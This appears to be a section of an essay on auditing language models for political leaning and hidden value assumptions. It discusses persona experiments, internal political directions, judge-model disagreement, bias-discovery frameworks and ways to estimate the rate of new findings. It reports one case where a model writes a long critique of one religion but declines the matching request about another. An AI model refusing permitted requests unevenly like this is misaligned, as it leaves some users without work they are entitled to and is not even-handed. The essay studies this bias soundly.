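If the weak claim is true, moving a model on one political dimension should also move it on others. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, political personas in the instructions that precede a conversation. The models then took 8values, a 70-item political quiz that gives separate scores for economics, diplomacy, government and society.

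In two follow-up tests, the personas combined positions on two axes. One test paired economics (left or right) with society (progressive or traditional). All seven models came closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional combinations than to the other two, by 5.8 to 12.9 points on 0-to-100 scales. The other test paired economics with government (libertarian or authoritarian). Six of the seven models came closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian combinations, while Grok 4.3 showed almost no difference between the two pairs.

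The personas also shifted scores on the axis from socially traditional to progressive, which they did not mention. When instructed to be economically right-wing and authoritarian, every model scored between 20 and 39, on the traditional side. Every model scored above 60, on the progressive side, under the other three combinations of economics and government.

This is good evidence for the weak claim in role play, but the quiz itself may produce some of the correlation. A single answer can count towards several axes, so changing it would shift several scores at once. Bućan and colleagues say that separating this effect from the models' own tendencies would require another questionnaire.

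The same test gives some evidence against the strong claim. On the plane of economics and government, GPT-5, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max reached all four requested quadrants. When instructed, they could play an authoritarian leftist or a right-wing libertarian, which would be impossible if one number determined both positions. The other three models stayed closer to their starting positions. All these results show how far instructions can move the models, but they give little evidence of how distinct two political dimensions are when a model has no assigned persona.

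Without a persona, Qwen chose "neutral" for 81.6% of the items and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for only 6.4%. Bućan and colleagues found that how often a model chose "neutral" was largely unrelated to its political position, although seven models are too few to rule out a correlation. The variation may reflect different judgements about whether a chatbot should take sides.

### Political directions inside the models

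Hu and colleagues looked for the same separation in the internal activity of eight small open models. They had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about news events on four dimensions, again based on 8values. For each dimension, they found a direction in the activity that distinguishes the two kinds of statement. If the four dimensions reduced to one axis, the directions for economic equality (left) and for strong civil authority (right) should be opposites, with a similarity near −1.

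In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the cosine similarity between the economic and civil directions was 0.85, so they nearly coincided. In a late layer it was −0.17, close to a right angle. The early result probably means little, because left-leaning and right-leaning statements had hardly separated there and the directions may reflect wording. The late result suggests that the model represents economic and civil questions largely separately. Hu and colleagues also trained a classifier on left–right alone, and it did worse on new kinds of text than classifiers trained on one dimension at a time.

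The researchers specified all four dimensions in advance, so this tests the strong claim but does not discover new dimensions. The leaning towards democracy or authoritarianism is likewise familiar in politics, although *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "new dimension" of political bias in models. The role-play results suggest that it correlates with economic left–right but is not identical to it.

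### Models placed among American politicians

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a space built from American politicians' preferences. The researchers had the models choose between pairs of policy proposals, then projected the models' choices onto principal components of the politicians' estimated values. This space has the same blind spot as the Swiss one, and the politicians' positions in it are themselves estimates from earlier research.

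The more informative part of the study concerns what Phan and colleagues call covert political bias. They gave models matching requests about 50 pairs of topics from opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique when asked to attack Christianity, but it declined to attack Islam in a similar way and offered a narrower critique. A judge model separately scored how similar the rhetoric was within each pair and how helpful each answer was.

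Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B to treat the two sides alike. Its score for consistent rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The model's policy preferences became somewhat more centrist but stayed within the same range. A model's treatment of the two sides can therefore change much more than its own position does.

Even-handedness looks like a dimension separate from left–right, but a low correlation would not establish that. Suppose five models have left–right positions of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their scores for even-handedness are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The correlation is zero, yet even-handedness depends entirely on distance from the centre. A fair test of the strong claim should therefore include both position and distance from the centre as predictors. Even-handedness between left and right is also defined by the left–right axis,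 so it is a poor example of a value unrelated to politics.

### Findings with no evident place on the axis

Better examples come from studies that did not start from politics. The practical and epistemic values that dominate Claude's conversations, such as thoroughness and logical coherence, have no obvious political side. Neither does the preference for drama or restraint in fiction that separated Grok 4 from other models. National ideology is a mixed case. The Communist Party feature in Qwen concerns politics, but loyalty to a state that calls itself socialist could fall at either end of a Western left-right axis.

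Many findings about how people should live could go at either end too.

| Finding | Why it might count as left | Why it might count as right |
|---|---|---|
| Models recommend talking where commenters recommend leaving | Faith in therapy and open discussion | Wish to preserve the marriage |
| Connection with others loses to personal growth | Freedom from traditional duties | Respect for ambition |
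| The father has no say in where he lives | Trust in professional care | Trust in the family's authority |
| Emma finds a new job within six weeks | None evident | Confidence in the job market |

It is too easy to argue after the fact that a discovered dimension reduces to left and right. If a sceptic would have explained either a finding or its opposite as left-wing, the claim predicts nothing. The sceptic should state the direction of the correlation before anyone calculates it, just as auditors should write down their expectations before a search.

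Even a dimension with no evident place on the left-right scale, such as thoroughness, might correlate with political leaning across models, because the same developers train for both. A regression across many models could reveal that correlation, but not whether one caused the other.

An auditor could test this more directly with political personas, giving one model the father's case a hundred times with a left-wing persona, a hundred times with a right-wing one and a hundred times with none, then counting how often the answer suggests asking him. If the rate were 5% in all three conditions, political leaning would have no visible effect on this assumption in that model. If it were 5% without a persona, 30% with the left-wing persona and 5% with the right-wing one, that would support the weak claim. The auditor would still have to check that the left-wing persona had changed the model's politics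 and not just made it ask more questions about everything.

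## Why automated searches return to familiar values, and how often they do not

A discovered dimension can have nothing to do with left and right and still be thoroughly familiar, like thoroughness or respect for elders. Sceptics therefore have a broader argument than the political one. In most discovery methods a language model reads the answers and describes them, and it may find mainly what it can already name:

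1. The auditing model learned from much the same text as the audited model, so it takes the same things for granted.
2. It has to describe its findings in existing vocabulary.
3. When it summarises thousands of descriptions, it merges rare findings into common ones.

If these premises all hold, a search will return benevolence and honesty more or less regardless of what the audited model assumes, but some of the premises are weaker than others.

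### Shared text, shared words and merged findings

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't measure how much two models' data overlap, though the overlap is probably large. It may not prevent discovery. A model that leaves an 81-year-old father out of its own advice may still answer correctly when asked whether he had a say, though thinking of that question is harder. VibeCheck's proposer missed that GPT-3.5 makes up facts, perhaps because the proposer also makes up facts, but this is only one case and its cause is uncertain.

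To test the premise directly, researchers could write two sets of answers about ageing parents, one that always recommends consulting the parent and one that never does, and have a model label the values in each. If the premise is right, the model should often label the first set "respect for autonomy", because it departs from the model's own habit, and seldom label the second "disregard for autonomy", because it matches that habit. If the model labels both sets equally well, shared training text is a poor explanation for what searches miss.

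Automated searches are limited to existing vocabulary, but so are human auditors, and they do sometimes discover things. A new combination of old words can describe a new assumption. The survey *Transforming Science with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from social science. Using only existing terms, a language model proposed that people in collectivist cultures engage in more conspicuous consumption than people in individualistic ones. Social scientists found this potentially novel and counterintuitive, because earlier research suggested that collectivist cultures discourage displays of wealth.

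Whether such a combination counts as new depends on what it is compared with. *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation* (2025) treats novelty as the degree to which a hypothesis differs from existing knowledge. A sentence built from words such as "autonomy" and "family" will never look new compared with a list of those words, but many such sentences will look new compared with a list of claims. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) compares hypotheses with claims. It has GPT-4o rate scientific hypotheses from 1 to 10, with 1 to 3 for those that restate one cited paper and 8 to 10 for non-obvious recombinations that no single cited source contains. GPT-4o is given only the hypothesis and its citations, however, so a hypothesis copied from an uncited paper could also score well.

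Combinations of values are easy to generate, since the 3,307 values from *Values in the Wild* alone form millions of pairs. A combination is a finding only if it describes something that its parts do not. Suppose 70% of a model's advice includes a question about what the affected person wants, but only 5% of its advice about old parents does. Its average score for autonomy would be high, but "autonomy" alone would describe it poorly. An auditor could check a more accurate description, "autonomy, except for old parents", on new prompts.

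The vocabulary premise is therefore a bigger problem for some methods than for others. Huang and colleagues limited each label to four words, which leaves little room to state an exception. The hypotheses in D5 are sentences, and Pope and colleagues allowed up to 100 words.

Merging is the most serious of the three problems. It can replace even an accurate label, such as "lets the father decide", with one of the stress test's 26 categories. It is also the easiest to fix, because researchers can keep the original labels.

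Rare findings can also be lost when a model ranks candidates. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that judge models favour conventional ideas and discard novel ones. The claim is about scientific hypotheses, but an auditor who asked a judge model for the ten most plausible value differences would run the same risk.

### Validation by familiarity

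Researchers can themselves filter out unfamiliar values through the standard they use to decide whether a result is real. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for adjusting how strongly a model's answers emphasise several values at once. The method first needs a list of values, and the paper describes its pipeline as discovering one automatically from a set of questions.

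They began with twelve candidates drawn from Schwartz's values, Moral Foundations Theory and environmental ethics. A DeepSeek model marked which candidates each of 1,255 climate questions from the website StackExchange involved. The researchers then grouped candidates that tended to occur together:

| Group | Candidates in it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Technology and economics | Efficiency, technological optimism |
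| Social justice | Present equity, care, fair procedure, liberty |
| Future ethics | Future equity, precaution, ecology, resilience |

They note that the groups correspond to established frameworks "without being designed to". For example, social justice matches Schwartz's universalism and benevolence. They see this correspondence as validation that the grouping recovered a recognisable structure.

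The match is weak evidence because the candidate values came from those frameworks, and any sensible grouping of Schwartz's values will resemble his framework. The familiar names also make the less expected results easy to miss. Liberty, which the researchers define as individual autonomy and freedom from regulation, was grouped with equity and care, where few political theorists would have put it. Tradition, the twelfth candidate, is in none of the four groups. The researchers also tried unsupervised clustering, but they concluded that it did not recover value structure and didn't use it. They may well have been right, but a search that drops groupings because they don't look like values can't discover an unfamiliar value.

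Suppose a search returns 20 groups, of which 12 are real and familiar, four are real and unfamiliar, and four are noise. An auditor who keeps only the groups that match a published framework will remove all the noise, but also all four discoveries. The final list would contain only familiar groups however many real but unfamiliar ones the search had returned, yet someone could cite it as evidence that models have only familiar values.

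There is still a reasonable case for the standard, because clusters are often meaningless, and one that resembles something psychologists have studied for decades is more likely to be real than one that resembles nothing. Huang and colleagues' comparison with Schwartz and Rokeach is a useful check that a taxonomy hasn't missed well-known values. Such comparisons become harmful when researchers reject any cluster that lacks a match.

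Other tests apply equally to familiar and unfamiliar values, and Pan and colleagues ran some of them. They trained simple classifiers to detect the four groups from a model's internal activity. The classifiers worked on questions held out from training and were almost as accurate on climate questions from a different website. A group called "asks the old person first" could pass or fail the same tests even if no framework mentioned it.

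### Findings that depend on the judge

Language models often read the same text differently, although the shared-text premise suggests they would read it alike. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from different developers the transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. Each model scored every transcript on 13 measures, using the same definitions and scales. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity, one of the measures closest to a value.

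The researchers also ran a principal component analysis on the seven sets of scores for each measure. The first component, which represents what the models have in common, held 60% of the variation on average. This sounds like more agreement than it is. If *k* judges all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1) r) / k

Seven uncorrelated judges would still produce a share of 1/7, or 14%. A correlation of 0.52 produces 59%, so the 60% mostly restates the same moderate agreement.

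In a separate analysis of the raw scores, about 34% of the variation came from differences between transcripts on which the models agreed, 33% from some models giving higher scores throughout, and 32% from models responding differently to particular transcripts.

The models sometimes disagreed about whether a dimension was present at all. The Claude and Qwen models gave more than 99% of the calls a political-risk score of exactly zero, while the other five models gave nonzero scores to 12% to 42% of them. In one call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the call 0.75, citing the tariffs. Qwen's model also mentioned the tariffs but scored the call zero because it didn't classify them as a political risk. An auditor using only Qwen would report that political risk was absent from the texts.

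Models did not agree more when they were confident. When both models in a pair were relatively confident, their average correlation was 0.48, slightly lower than usual. The researchers also rescored 250 calls with two models current in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which agreed more than their predecessors. The correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for how clearly managers answered and from 0.37 to 0.61 for a measure based on counting specific details.

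Earnings calls are very different from family advice, but the steering study found a similar pattern with values. DeepSeek and GPT-4o each judged which of two answers put more emphasis on a given value. They agreed moderately on single pairs, with a kappa of 0.39, but their average scores for the best method over hundreds of pairs were almost the same, at 15.4% and 15.3%.

Averaging therefore makes common findings more reliable but helps rare ones least. If a search attributes an assumption to a model based on four answers, a second judge might accept only one of them. Dependence on the judge can also make a finding look newer than it is, because a judge that interprets "integrity" in an unusual way will repeat that interpretation each time it rereads the answers, so the interpretation looks reliable.

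### The Bias Association Discovery Framework

Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, make one of the most direct claims to novelty. (Their group is separate from the one behind the steering study.) They say that their framework extracts "both known and previously unrecognized associations" between demographic groups and descriptive concepts. It works as follows:

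1. A model writes stories of at most ten sentences about one or two characters in one of 87 places, such as a bank or a nursing home. The prompt indicates each character's gender by a first name, or states their race or religion.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, lists each character's defining features, rechecks the list against the story, and splits compound features into simple ones.
3. A program merges features whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.63, and picks one wording at random to represent each merged set.
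4. For each type of place, the program selects the features that are associated with a group.
5. Qwen3-32B removes features that belong to a group by definition, such as "female" for women.

The two-character version produces about 29,600 stories per model. The stories came from two small Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-8B, so the specific associations may not hold for larger or newer models.

The second step can lose new combinations by splitting them. Its instructions give the example of splitting "confident public speaker" into "confident" and "public speaker". They forbid splits that would destroy the meaning, but a phrase like "decides for her father" still seems at risk of being split. The instructions also exclude minor and one-off details, where an unmarked default would often appear.

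Merging seems to have done little harm in the researchers' check of 50 sampled stories, where no merged set mixed features with different meanings. But 50 stories contain few features that could be confused. Among tens of thousands of stories, many more features lie close together, so merging at the same threshold is more likely to combine some that differ in meaning.

The selection in the fourth step uses a distinctiveness score,

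S(Y, A) = (n_A − n_min) / N_A

where n_A is the number of stories in which a character from group A has feature Y, N_A is the number of stories with a character from group A, and n_min is the count for whichever other group has the feature least often. The framework keeps an association if S is above zero and a chi-squared test finds that the feature's frequency differs between groups at the 5% level.

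Comparing a group with only the lowest of the others is a weak test. Suppose four groups have 500 stories each, and "puts family first" appears in them as follows.

| Group | Stories with the feature | S | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.04 | Yes |
| B | 60 | 0.08 | Yes |
| C | 55 | 0.07 | Yes |
| D | 20 | 0 | No |

The differences are easily significant, so the framework would associate the feature with three of the four groups, including group A, which has it less often than average. The real finding would be that group D lacks it. The problem can't arise with only two groups, as in the gender comparison.

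The published lists show signs of this. In medical settings, "nervous" is among the top ten associations for both White and Asian characters, and "medical professional" is on the lists for both Asian and Middle Eastern characters.

Pan and colleagues also describe no correction for the number of tests, whereas Pope and colleagues do. If chance alone had produced the accepted associations, their p-values would average about 0.025. The average was 0.016 in the two-character stories about race, so chance could account for almost two thirds of the associations there, as a rough upper limit. The associations are also often weak, with an average score in those stories of about 0.002, or two stories in a thousand.

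No step in the framework separates known associations from unrecognised ones. The final filter checks only whether a feature is true of a group by definition. With the main model and ordinary two-character prompts, the framework found nearly 6,000 combinations of group, feature and type of place. The paper doesn't report how many of these were new, and supports its claim with a few examples.

Two of these, "Black" with "entrepreneur" and "Asian" with "medical professional", are supposed to go beyond common or anticipated stereotypes. The second is hard to accept, because the Asian doctor is a very common stereotype in the United States. A third example, that Asian characters struggle to communicate, is an old stereotype about immigrants, and it ranked among the top associations when the prompt required negative experiences. Some associations that the researchers don't single out look less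 familiar, such as White characters who feel nostalgic at sports venues. Comparing the whole list with the stereotypes in existing bias tests would have given a first estimate of the share that was new.

### How to measure the rate of new findings

The work on this framework doesn't report what share of its findings was new to experts or to the literature, and neither do Huang and colleagues, Pope and colleagues, or Jiralerspong and Bricken. If anyone has published such a rate for value assumptions, it is not well known. How often automated searches go beyond familiar values is therefore an open question, though not an especially hard one to study.

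The rate of new findings depends on which of the four senses of "new" the auditor means. For unexpected findings, the natural measure is the share that nobody predicted in a list written before the search. Suppose a search returns 40 findings. One auditor's list contains 18 of them, so 22 (55%) were unexpected. A second auditor's list contains 16, including six from the first list. Together they predicted 28, so the unexpected share falls to 12 out of 40, or 30%. A useful report would therefore give the rate for one auditor, for two and so on.

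For unnamed and unreported findings, the auditor needs experts who don't know where each finding came from. Research on machine-generated scientific ideas shows why the experts' instructions matter. The survey *LLM4SR* (2025) describes a study with more than 100 language technology researchers, in which a language model's ideas were rated more novel than human ones but slightly less valid. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) points out that experts in such studies read a shuffled set of proposals and assume that nobody copied. Its own experts instead read machine-written proposals in their fields and looked for earlier work that each might have copied. They rated each proposal from 1 to 5, with 5 for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point.

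An idea can also be rated as novel without leading to novel work. According to *Transforming Science with Large Language Models*, expert reviewers judged the experimental results from machine-generated ideas less novel than those from human ideas.

Experts rating value assumptions should therefore have to search for the closest published concept and write it down before calling anything new. The auditor can also mix in decoys, which are known values in unfamiliar wording. If experts call a share *f* of the decoys new and a share *o* of the real findings new, and if they never miss a truly new one, the corrected rate is

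(o − f) / (1 − f)

Suppose they call 35% of the findings new, but also call 20% of the decoys new. The corrected rate is (0.35 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 19%. Without decoys, the auditor would have reported 35%, nearly twice the corrected rate.

### The Good–Turing estimate

A different question is how much a search would still turn up if it continued. Ecologists face it when they count species, and a standard answer is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a search has made *N* independent finds, and n₁ of the values appeared exactly once, then

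probability that the next find is a value not yet seen ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose an auditor draws 200 answers at random and a labeller names the main value in each. If 30 values appear only once, an estimated 30/200, or about 15%, of further answers would show a value new to that search. This is because, if any one of the 200 answers is set aside, its value is missing from the other 199 only when that answer is one of the 30. That is true of 15% of the answers, so the next answer drawn should have about the same chance of showing a new value.

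"Find" here means one value in one answer. Labels from the same answer are not independent, and neither are hypotheses from a proposer instructed to avoid earlier themes. The estimate also depends heavily on how the labels are processed before counting.

| What the auditor does with the labels | Values seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them as written | 30 | 15% |
| Merges ten of the 30 into more common values with the same meaning | 20 | 10% |
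| Sorts everything into broad categories, two of which occur once | 2 | 1% |
| Drops every label that occurs only once | 0 | 0% |

The second row is a sensible correction, because two wordings of one value shouldn't count as two values. In the third row, the search looks almost complete only because the categories are too broad to show anything new. The last row is close to what Huang and colleagues had to do to protect users' privacy, so nobody can calculate a meaningful estimate from their published list.

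The literature may already name a value that is new to the search. To estimate how often further finds would be both new to the search and unnamed, experts could check the 30 values that appeared once. If six had no name in the literature, the same reasoning would give 6/200, or about 3% of further finds. Six is a small count, and another judge might label some of the values differently, so the auditor should repeat the whole calculation with a second judge.

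The estimate covers only values that the search can find. If the prompt bank had no questions about old parents, or if the labeller named only what an answer expresses, the search could run to 20,000 finds and still miss the assumption that the father has no say, even as the estimate fell towards zero.
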